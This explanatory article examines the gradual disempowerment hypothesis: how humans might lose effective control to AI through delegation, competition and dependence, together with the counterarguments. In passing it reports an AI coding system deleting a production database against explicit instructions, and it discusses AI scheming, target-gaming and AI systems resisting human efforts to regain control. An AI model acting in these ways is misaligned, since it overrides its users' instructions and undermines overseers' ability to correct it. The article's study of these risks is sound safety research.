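# Whether humanity could hand control to AI gradually, and why uneven adoption between countries matters

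## What it means to lose control without a takeover

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, "loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. The best-known version is a takeover, in which a very capable system deceives its overseers, resists shutdown and takes control against their will. Researchers have also described a slower version without a takeover, in which people hand work and decisions to AI because it handles them well and cheaply. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but after enough of them nobody can take back control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

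Formal control is the legal or official right to make or overturn a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to understand a decision, change it and cope with the consequences of changing it. People often have formal control without effective control, even when no AI is involved. A firm may own its accounting software outright, but if the one contractor who understood the code has retired, the firm will probably leave the code alone. Delegation, in which an AI system makes or carries out a decision that a person used to make, can shift much of the effective control away from people without changing who has formal control.

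Delegation alone is not a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to revise the arrangement. In their view, permanent disempowerment begins only when people no longer have realistic means of restoring their influence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in levels, so a person can lose it over details but keep it over the main outcome. The definition also implies that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

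### A tax office in five stages

Suppose a country's tax office employs 5,000 officials to assess returns, set penalties and hear appeals. By law, the head of the office may overturn any assessment, and this law stays the same throughout the example.

At first the AI only advises. An official opens a bakery's tax return, sees a note that the deductions look high for a business of that size, and decides what to do. If the office cancels the AI contract on Friday, work resumes on Monday, a little more slowly.

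In the second stage, the AI drafts each assessment and an official checks it against the file before approving it. Each official clears perhaps three times as many cases, so the office stops replacing people who retire. Going back to working without the AI would now mean a backlog and a year of hiring, but all the remaining staff can still assess a tax return from scratch.

The third stage can arrive without anyone deciding on it. The drafts are nearly always right and the daily quota is set on that basis, so officials who read every file in full will miss it, and they approve by default instead. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions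 in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from assessing tax, but the quota in the example also discourages extra effort. The office can still reverse course if it cuts quotas, demands written reasons and hires for several years while refunds arrive late. Its older staff can train the newcomers, though some of its younger staff have never assessed a return unaided.

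In the fourth stage, the office makes the practice official. The AI decides, and the 300 remaining officials audit one in every 200 cases. They will catch a wrong sum, but they will have more trouble spotting a slow change in how the system treats family businesses, because they learned what a normal case looks like from the system's own decisions. Their skills are also fading, which can happen fast. The same review cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support arrived. The government could still reverse course, but it would have to rebuild a profession, which would be expensive. It would need a training school, years of running people and machine side by side, and probably a simpler tax code.

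In the fifth stage, the last people who could run the office without the AI retire. By then the tax code has grown so long that only the system can apply it, and banks, courts and the pension service take their figures directly from the system. The head of the office still has the authority to overturn any assessment, and the minister can still order the system switched off, but the state would then stop collecting most of its revenue. Even at this stage, the government might be able to reverse course, for instance with officials on loan from a country that never relied on AI so heavily. That could take a decade, and the government would have to pay for it while short of money.

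The handover is hard to date to a single stage. The office announces that the AI decides in the fourth stage, but officials had already stopped deciding in the third, and the government could still have reversed the fourth. The fifth stage makes reversal nearly impossible, yet nobody chose it and no document records it. Over the whole sequence, the disruption caused by going back grows from a slow Monday to a fiscal crisis, and fewer people are able to notice the change.

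The AI is intent-aligned throughout, which means that it tries to do what its user or owner wants. One could reasonably argue that the country has lost nothing worth keeping, as long as parliament can find out whether the system did as instructed. If parliament raises the tax rate by one point and the money comes in, it has set a goal and achieved it, which is control at the level that matters. But Chin and colleagues also require a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening for control, and in the fifth stage nearly everything parliament can learn about the tax system comes from the system itself.

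### Active and passive loss of control

The tax office example illustrates passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising control because they rely on AI or cannot follow it. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew this distinction and said that passive loss of control can happen because decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or because people trust the system strongly and nobody requires them to check it. In the tax office, trust is the cause at the third stage, and opacity is also a cause by the fifth. The report also acknowledged that the field had no standard terminology and that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study".

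The 2026 edition also gives passive scenarios little attention. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A footnote restricts the chapter to active scenarios and refers readers to a later chapter on human autonomy, which covers some of the passive ones. That chapter describes as highly speculative the possibility that individual reliance on AI could add up to society-wide effects.

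Governments and researchers do not agree on a definition either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared the main candidates and found a conflict between the two with the broadest consensus, which come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the 2025 edition of the safety report. Their example is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers that incident, because the user could not reliably direct the system. The 2025 report's definition excludes it, because that definition requires "no clear path to regaining control" and people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues also noted that the 2025 wording left open whether a possible but ruinously expensive recovery would count. The 2026 wording settles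 that question, which the tax office case also raises.

Researchers also differ on whose control is at stake. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a definition centred on developers, which would exclude the tax office.

| Definition | Loss of control means that | Does the fifth stage count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguable: the minister can shut it down, at ruinous cost |
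| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | It meets the cost test, but the chapter sets passive cases aside |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, US Senate (2025) | AI defies its instructions, exceeds its intended scope, subverts oversight or becomes harmfully unpredictable | Probably not: the AI does as instructed |
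| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | developers cannot reliably predict or steer an AI system | No: the developer still can |
| Chin and colleagues | people cannot set attainable goals and reliably achieve them | Yes for the office, perhaps not for parliament |

The methods researchers use to sort scenarios also tend to miss slow drift. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and kept 12 scenarios concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, including blackouts, engineered pandemics and a large war. They left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", which is defensible in a document about emergency preparedness. But gradual disempowerment could happen in a booming economy, so a method that measures severity by economic damage would have trouble detecting it.

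The two kinds of loss are still connected, because passive loss can give a misbehaving system access that it would otherwise have to take. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction could set off a severe loss of control. It gives two routes to this state. One is entirely human-led, with organisations putting highly capable systems into high-stakes work and granting them wide permissions. A tax office in its fourth or fifth stage has done this.

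### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The hypothesis concerns many institutions changing in the same way, since one tax office does not disempower anyone by itself. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment that could result.

Under relative disempowerment, humans stay well off but hold a shrinking share of influence. The share of national income paid for human work falls towards zero, and people live comfortably on investments or public payments. Elections continue, and the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. The paper compares the cultural effects to the situation of many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who are marginal within modern states.

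Under absolute disempowerment, humans can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people could not afford necessities even in a rich economy. A state that no longer needed its citizens' labour might come to treat them as a security risk.

People disagree about whether the relative kind is a harm. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, though they grant that its cultural form is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Someone who cares only about living standards could accept it as long as those standards didn't fall, but they might. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, which the paper calls implicit alignment. People whom no institution depends on have little to bargain with if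 conditions get worse.

### A country's capability and its adoption

The discussion so far has treated society as a single unit. In practice, countries will move through stages like these at different speeds, and technically stronger countries won't necessarily move faster.

A country's AI capability is the quality of the AI that its own companies and laboratories build. Its adoption is how widely and deeply it uses AI, wherever the AI comes from. Few countries build frontier AI, the most capable systems existing at a given time. The 2025 safety report described a gap in capability when it wrote of an "AI R&D divide", with the largest percentage of elite researchers and most of the top institutions in the United States. A country's adoption can be well ahead of its capability because of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others who copy, buy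 or learn it. A middle power, meaning a country with an advanced economy but no frontier AI developer of its own, could run its tax office in the fifth stage on a rented foreign system, while the country that built the system might keep its own tax officials in the second.

Adoption has both breadth, the share of people, firms or agencies that use AI at all, and depth, how far they have delegated to it. Suppose two countries each have a hundred public agencies. In the first, ninety use AI for advice. In the second, only ten use it, but all ten have reached the fifth stage, and they include the tax office, the central bank and the army's supply service. The first country would rank far ahead in a survey of whether agencies use AI, though the second has given up much more effective control.

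### Where the idea comes from

People worried about losing control to machines before computers existed. In 1863 Samuel Butler, under the pen name Cellarius, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued, with some irony, that people were growing more subservient to machines "day by day" and would end up as well-treated domestic animals. He called for the destruction of every machine and added that, if this was already impossible, the servitude had begun. It is hard to find a better test of effective control than whether people could still destroy the machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing later cited Butler's 1872 novel, *Erewhon*, when discussing the loss of control to machines.

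E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes something close to the fifth stage of the tax office example. A Machine feeds and houses humanity, and its attendants each know their own duties, but nobody understands the whole system. As parts of it break, people complain and then get used to the faults, until everything fails at once.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a different problem, badly chosen goals. He imagined a war-game machine that wins on points but sacrifices everything the people of its country care about.

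The idea of dependence on machines reappeared in *Wired* magazine in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski had predicted that people would drift into relying on machines until they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano combined dependence with badly chosen goals, describing AI that gets ever better at meeting measurable targets while people lose control of the future. Kulveit and colleagues gave the idea its present name in 2025, and by October 2026 the name had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

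## The argument that control would drift away

Parliament, the press and voters can still force a change when a single tax office can no longer work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these outside checks could all weaken at the same time, because implicit alignment lasts only as long as economies, states and cultures need people. AI could end that need even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

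### The six claims

The argument has six core claims, some about the world as it is and others about what would happen as AI takes over more of the work.

1. Large social systems, such as governments and markets, serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to (empirical).
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought (empirical, though it is a claim about causes and so harder to check).
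3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken (prediction).
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people (empirical), and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do (prediction).
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse (empirical).
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive (prediction). The authors call this an existential catastrophe, which is also a value judgement.

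The argument's opening claim is generous to existing systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses the argument but thinks these systems often do a terrible job and survive because rich societies have so much to waste. Many dictatorships needed their subjects' labour and still starved or imprisoned them. Being useful probably puts a floor under how badly a state or an economy treats people, but that floor can be very low. The argument depends only on the floor existing and on AI being able to remove it.

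Separately from the six claims, the paper argues that AI will in fact replace people, because organisations that keep people in jobs AI does better will lose to those that don't. Mowshowitz adds a premise that he thinks the paper leaves unstated: AI systems will increasingly act without an owner's direct control, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who give it up. Without that premise, a critic can reply that people will own the AI systems and so remain in charge.

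Mowshowitz thinks the whole "gradual" process could take only a few years. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. That estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, humanity is partly disempowered in this way and then either fails to align an AI system or faces a much faster takeover.

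### Workers and customers

People steer an economy explicitly when they decide what to buy, and they also steer it by working in it. Firms have to pay the staff they need, so growth reaches most households without anyone arranging it. Staff also use their own judgement at work. A pharmacist can query a dangerous prescription, and an engineer can refuse to sign off a bridge.

Kulveit and colleagues give two figures for how much the US economy still depends on people. The labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers, is about 60%. Consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. (The two overlap, since one counts the economy by who earns the money and the other by who spends it.)

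If AI became cheap enough to cut labour's share of national income from 60% to 10%, households that lived on wages would have to rely on what they own and what the state gives them, and most own little beyond a home and a pension. With households spending less, more businesses would build power stations and data centres for other businesses, and fewer would make things like school shoes. GDP could still grow quickly, because spending on data centres counts towards it just as spending on shoes does.

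Wages might give little warning of this. One figure in the paper shows them rising as automation advances, then collapsing before it is complete. The rise is plausible because people doing the remaining work become the bottleneck and can charge more for it, until machines can do enough of that work too. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine human and AI workers, produces a similar pattern for jobs. Under some conditions, firms in the model gradually reduce the human share of their workforce, while under others, AI production becomes cheaper and an industry replaces its human firms all at once. An economy could go through the slow phase first, so a government watching the unemployment rate might see a mild problem for years and then a spike.

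Duvenaud expects life to look good for the average person at first, as goods and services get cheaper, and the danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled enough times that land, energy or some other basic resource runs short. A family might be living comfortably on its own acre, but by then the same acre could support a great deal of computing, and the rest of society might start to see the family's use of it as selfish. Duvenaud compares the owners of such an economy to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had the land and the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is loose, since the aristocrats did not own the factories, and Duvenaud described this as one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story.

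### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Most governments get their money by taxing people who work and buy things. They also need people to carry out their decisions, and those people can delay, leak or refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helps protect the vote, because a government that ignores an election still has to persuade a hostile population to work, pay taxes and obey.

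"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours. In this account, democracy spread through competition, because countries that educated their people and gave them a say in government could outfight and outproduce their rivals. If AI does the producing and the fighting, that advantage disappears. The government can collect its revenue from a few AI companies and police the streets with drones, and AI has replaced the officials who might have refused orders.

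The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and predicts that states which tax AI capital instead of workers will likewise lose their incentive to look after citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse" (*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), after the resource curse, the hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties.

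Researchers dispute how strong the resource curse is, and the comparison with AI is imperfect. Today's democracies would already have courts, parties and a free press when they began to receive AI revenue, so their outcome may be closer to Norway's than to Venezuela's. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. On the other hand, even the richest oil state needs soldiers and officials and has to keep them reasonably content. AI could do their work, which would remove that constraint as well.

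Mowshowitz doubts that the tax link matters much, since plenty of people in rich democracies pay no income tax and still vote. He thinks ordinary people have influence because of what they could do if the government pushed them too far, such as rebelling or not turning up for work. If he is right, citizens would lose influence once the government could replace them at work and on the battlefield, even if it kept taxing them.

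Mass unemployment might also give governments a new reason to restrict freedom. States tolerate protest partly because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all day. Duvenaud imagines a country where 30% or 40% of people have unlimited free time and AI to help them organise, and thinks its government would crack down to survive. The government would also no longer need to leave people free to move around for work.

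*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), however, argues that AI will weaken authoritarian states in the longer term, because AI agents have no loyalty or sense of honour for a regime to draw on, outsiders can hack them remotely, and more citizens will become idle and disaffected. If this is correct, rulers lose control too, and citizens do not get it back. If it is wrong and the AI agents obey, citizens lose influence to the people at the top, so power becomes more concentrated but stays with humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes roughly this objection, arguing that political leaders and the heads of the biggest AI companies should be able to keep their power unless the AI is misaligned. The argument about the state therefore gives more support to the claim that most people would lose control than to the claim that everyone would.

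### Ideas and their human hosts

Implicit alignment takes its least familiar form in culture. A song, a religion or a political movement has always needed people to learn it, like it enough to remember it, and pass it on. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them therefore tend to spread poorly. The Shakers, a Protestant sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth-century United States and have only a handful today. This check is slow and unreliable, as the history of tobacco advertising shows, but it loosely ties the survival of ideas to the survival of people.

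AI can already write, select and summarise what people read. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to take on most roles in culture, including companion. A story could then spread because AI systems kept generating and recommending it, whether or not it helped its readers. Some ideas might pass mainly between machines, with no human reader to be harmed or to lose interest. AI could also produce and test variations far faster than people do, which would leave less time to notice that something popular was harmful.

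This part of the argument is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of whether a culture serves the people in it. Imitation could also plausibly work against the drift. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people whom AI-made culture exploits will visibly do badly, while those who choose more wisely will gain status and imitators. But that depends on people being able to see who is doing well, and much of what they know about strangers' lives would reach them through the same feeds that carry AI-made culture.

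### Losses that feed each other

Normally, one system can make up for the failures of another. If factories poison a river, voters can elect a government that stops them, and if the government turns oppressive, workers can strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken these defences together. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI have reason to lobby against limits on doing so and to fund campaigns that make it seem normal. Each success gives them more money to spend on the next. A state that uses AI to shape what citizens read and believe makes it harder for them to organise against the companies or the state itself.

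Using one system to fix a problem in another can also move the problem without removing it. The paper's example is redistribution. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every adult $2,000 a month. People can still buy food and pay their rent, but they depend on a single source of income, whereas a worker who disliked one employer could look for another. Their living standards now depend on their political influence, and if the rentier-state comparison holds, that influence is shrinking because the government no longer relies on taxing their work.

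Duvenaud thinks such payments would also set people against each other. When people create their own wealth, one person's success rarely makes a neighbour poorer. If everyone lives on shares of a fixed fund, more for one group means less for another, so people have a motive to argue that their neighbours' way of life deserves less support. He conceded that this might not be a "slam-dunk argument", since people could also campaign together for a larger fund.

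Pensioners are an awkward case for this part of the theory. Many of them no longer work and live mainly on state payments, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. A defender of the theory could reply that most adults still work and expect to retire, so the state depends on people who care what happens to pensions. There has never been a democracy in which most adults did not work and lived mainly on state payments.

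### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a slow loss of control through ordinary incentives before Kulveit and colleagues did. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well, so it helps more with reducing reported crimes than with preventing crime, and more with persuading people than with helping them work out what is true.

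Suppose a police chief tells an AI system to bring down reported burglaries. The system could send patrols to the right streets. It could also test a thousand versions of the online reporting form and find that a longer one cuts reports by 8%. The second method is cheaper, and in the annual statistics both would appear only as a drop in reported burglaries.

At first, people would notice such gaps and choose better measures. Christiano expected this to get harder as the systems became more complex, until people had to leave the task of fixing the measures to systems that were also pursuing measurable targets. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer. Investors would own increasingly profitable companies and try to do some good with the profits, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

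Christiano's claim is close to the one by Kulveit and colleagues that AI may follow bad incentives more effectively, but his describes what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", whereas theirs is meant to hold even for AI that does what its user wants. In the burglary example, if the chief's promotion depends on the statistics, the chief wants lower statistics. An intent-aligned system would deliver them, even though the residents wanted fewer burglaries, because its user is the chief.

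Two years later, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021) shifted attention from the goals of any particular AI system to processes that keep going whoever carries them out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade that person alone.

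His main story concerns a "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and companies that use it less fall behind. Managers gradually hand their jobs over to software, and then engineers do too. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, so neither courts nor regulators can identify any harm. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, everyone depends on them and nobody can stop them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy the farmland, water and air that people need.

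Critch then retells the story with the details changed. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way, because competition takes business away from whatever produces more slowly, whether that is a person, a bank or a regulator. If this is right, fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company achieves little, since another will take its place. Critch would prefer to reduce the competitive pressure itself, though he admits that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable.

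The ending is the weakest part of the story. A company that destroys the air its shareholders breathe is plainly not serving them, so it looks as though the AI systems were misaligned all along. In a more modest version that avoids this problem, a board meets its AI chief executive every week to go through the main decisions. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them, so the board moves to monthly meetings and then to an annual report. The AI obeys at every step. Each board might prefer that all of them kept the weekly meetings, but a board that was the only one to keep them would fall behind. This would also explain how the people at the top could lose control, which the argument about the state left open.

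### Dependence that deepens itself

Competition explains why people hand decisions to AI, but not why they could not take them back later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want the United States to adopt AI quickly for the sake of its economy and armed forces, so they have no general objection to automation.

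The argument is that control would drift away through a cycle. AI begins with emails and administrative tasks, moves on to complex projects and then runs whole departments and supply chains. As this happens, business becomes faster and more complex, and people need more AI to keep pace. A purchasing manager whose suppliers all answer within a day can negotiate without AI. If the suppliers' AI systems revise their prices every few seconds, the manager needs an AI system too, which further increases the speed everyone else has to match.

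Eventually essential infrastructure cannot run without AI, and people have lost the skills to take over its work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm. The pressure to adopt AI is even stronger for armed forces, because a military without it would lose to one that had it.

The power grid is a useful comparison, but it also suggests a limit to the argument. Rich societies have depended on electricity for a century without losing control of it, because engineers understand the grid and regulators can change how it works. People lose control of something they depend on only when they can no longer understand or change it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which commerce moves too fast for people to understand, but they do not estimate how quickly this might happen.

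AI systems might also stop people from taking back control. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared advanced AI to a workforce that has become much more powerful than the people it works for. At some point, he argued, those people can no longer reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI system that does not want them to. This scenario goes beyond dependence to active loss of control, since it assumes that AI systems have their own aims and the power to act on them. The passive version of the argument relies only on cost and lost skills, which are weaker barriers. People have rebuilt industries after wars.

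### How capable the AI would have to be

Some steps in the argument would work only if AI outperformed people at nearly everything. Others need much less.

| Step | AI that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Institutions hit their targets and miss their purpose | Systems that can optimise a number |
| AI shapes most of what people read and watch | Systems that hold attention cheaply |
| Staff lose the skills to take work back | Systems reliable enough that checking rarely seems worthwhile |
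| The state no longer relies on taxing its citizens' work | An AI industry large enough to tax instead |
| The state no longer needs its citizens' obedience | Systems that can police, fight and administer |
| Owners stop supervising | Systems that decide better or faster without a person involved |
| Most human work loses its market value | Systems cheaper than people at nearly all work, including physical work |
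| People cannot regain control or secure necessities | A machine economy that can maintain and defend itself |

The rentier-state comparison applies more widely than its proponents tend to notice. Oil cannot do any job better than a person, yet it may have loosened the tie between some governments and their citizens simply by bringing in money. By the same reasoning, a small country that hosted a few very profitable data centres could start to resemble an oil state while nearly all its citizens still had jobs.

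Most accounts of gradual disempowerment nevertheless go through the labour market, which is a more demanding route. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models it as a sequence in which AI with general capabilities displaces human labour, and people then lose their autonomy and eventually cannot afford to survive. If AI can do only part of the work, the sequence may stop at the first step, because displaced workers can move to the jobs that remain. Those jobs can even give workers power. If AI ran everything at a port except the cranes, a few dozen crane operators could close it by going on strike.

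That would protect some human influence, but not everyone's. The crane operators would have more leverage than before, and the clerks they used to work with would have none. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If a team of ten does the work of fifty, the other forty people would need other work. Many people could therefore lose influence to people who work with AI before anyone loses it to AI itself.

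The owners would lose control as well only if human involvement became a handicap. This is a stricter condition than AI being better than people, since a person and an AI system together may still do better than the AI system alone. It could be met early in work where speed matters most, such as trading or missile defence, and much later in work where a person adds something the system lacks. Some owners will also accept a small disadvantage to stay in charge, as family firms do now. How long they can do so depends on how large the disadvantage is and how fierce the competition is.

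The last step in the table requires the most. While people still mine the copper, repair the power lines and build the chip factories, they can stop the machines by refusing to work. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the AI researcher known as Davidad, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult, but thought an irrecoverable loss of control could come within one to five years, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold over people. That gap is hard to reconcile with the power of physical workers to strike. If control is to be lost irrecoverably while machines still need human labor, the people who could stop them must be unwilling to do so or unable to agree on it.

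## The argument that humans would stay in charge

Most critics of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis start from the premise that people who could still stop a harmful change would have good reasons to do so, and very capable AI to help them. These critics tend to accept that AI could take over most human work and that many people would lose influence as a result, but they doubt that company owners and government leaders would lose it too.

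### Three conditions for keeping control

In response to Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this debate, agreed that society serves people partly because it needs their work. But the commenter thought humans would probably stay in charge as long as three conditions held.

One condition is that AI systems do not lie egregiously or tamper with the measurements people use to check on them. Developers would not need perfect AI for this, only the ability to prevent gross deception if they wanted to. Some deception would still happen, as fraud does in business now, but the commenter expected people to set up AI "police" to keep it rare. Another condition is that AI systems do not get strong property rights until people are fairly confident that the systems share human values. AI might run an entire company, but people would own the profits.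 The last condition is that no global war becomes so desperate that governments would risk destroying humanity to win it.

Under these conditions, shareholders would know what their AI systems were doing and could put them to other uses. Politicians would notice when a policy had terrible results, even if they could not follow how the AI arrived at it. The commenter imagined a country where people starve while the government builds gold statues to AI gods, and asked what would prevent a politician from winning an election by promising to stop building them.

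The commenter was far from certain that the conditions would hold. For AI systems able to replace people, the commenter put the chance of scheming, in which a system pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals, at perhaps 20%. Even without scheming, there was perhaps a 10% chance that the systems would lie egregiously despite some effort to prevent it. Together, these guesses give the honesty condition roughly a 28% chance of failing, which is high for the main premise of a reassuring argument. The commenter argued that such a failure would be catastrophic in many ways besides gradual disempowerment, so it may be better to work on honesty directly than on the slow drift of institutions.

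One of the paper's authors replied that people could become seriously disempowered without any of the conditions fully breaking down. Much of the harm that companies do comes from pursuing profit ruthlessly, often with claims that are technically true. A betting app could learn when each customer is about to quit and offer a free bet at that moment, without making a false claim. The author also thought that "obviously bad" was too low a standard, since politicians leave some such policies in place when their own incentives favor doing so. A chief executive who notices the company doing harm to stay competitive can close a department but cannot stop rivals from doing the same harm.

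The author expected the condition on AI rights to fail first. Legislators might never give AI systems the right to own property, but competition would push people to give them the power to make decisions. Mowshowitz makes a similar point against the economist Tyler Cowen. He thinks Cowen misread the paper by assuming that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Another commenter noted that an AI system with no legal rights could still do business through a person who lent it a name and a bank account.

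The original commenter wanted a concrete story, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and no human ends up with power, not even shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The author's reply described mechanisms but did not tell such a story. Duvenaud came closer in a separate exchange. He imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI system for its own use. Some officials want the system to put world peace first and others domestic interests, so its instructions are a muddle of both. The system never manages to arrange cooperation between countries, while factions at home compete to edit its instructions. It ends up devoted to the growth of one particular power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginal.

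Most people clearly lose in that story, but whoever runs the favoured power structure may not. Critch's production web ends with no human in charge, but it requires companies to destroy the air their own shareholders breathe. Nobody in the exchange produced a story that fully met the commenter's demand. This is a weakness in the hypothesis, though perhaps a modest one, since people who correctly see a change coming are often bad at predicting its details.

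### Owners and voters with honest advisers

Duvenaud credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with an obvious objection that the paper did not directly address. If AI systems faithfully serve the people they work for, those people can ask them what is likely to happen. Suppose a company's directors are considering handing most of their powers to an AI chief executive. Each director asks a separate AI adviser what will become of the board. If the honest answer is that the board will be irrelevant in five years, the directors will choose a different arrangement.

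This argument assumes only that directors, shareholders and politicians want to keep their own power. It does not assume that people are public-spirited or will even cooperate. Greenblatt accepts that organisations might deceive a great many people, but he finds it much harder to believe that they would deceive the very powerful people who run them without those people first having asked an AI system for advice.

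A commenter on Mowshowitz's review compared an AI system that readily accepts correction to a pair of prosthetic legs, rather than to servants carrying their user in a sedan chair. The user could go further and faster and would still decide where to go. The commenter admitted that research on building such systems was still at the conceptual stage.

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, does not think alignment solves the problem. He imagines two teams of people and AI competing for power for a week, after which the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing but insists that its people stay in charge. Krueger expects team A to survive, with its people no longer in control.

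Greenblatt thinks team B would give up almost nothing. Its AI could pursue power just as hard as team A's and defer to its people only about how to use that power in the long run. Keeping those people alive and safe would take a tiny fraction of the team's resources. If the teams start out equal, team B should therefore have nearly a 50% chance of winning.

The odds are worse if aligning the AI takes extra time. Greenblatt supposes that team B starts anywhere between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month on safety. It stays ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, a probability of 2/6. If a month's work has a 50% chance of aligning the AI, team B wins with its people in charge in 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of cases. That is a third of its original chance, but Greenblatt treats the delay as happening only once.

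Krueger expects people to face the same choice repeatedly. An honest AI system could tell its owner that it can build a successor that will win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner afraid of losing might well accept. After seven accepted offers, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Checking alignment may also remain expensive, in which case people who skip the checks will get ahead. Krueger also doubts there would be time to ask for advice. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let people think might not survive.

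Greenblatt is probably right that one serious delay is enough if a team can build AI that reliably aligns its own successors. But if each generation of AI brings a new trade-off between speed and safety, careful teams fall further behind each time. Nobody knows which will happen. Krueger is also pessimistic because he considers existing institutions full of corruption, coercion and failed cooperation. A commenter on his *Ten different ways of thinking about Gradual Disempowerment* agreed but called many of these "human safety problems", which suggests trying to find out why people behave unsafely and helping them do better.

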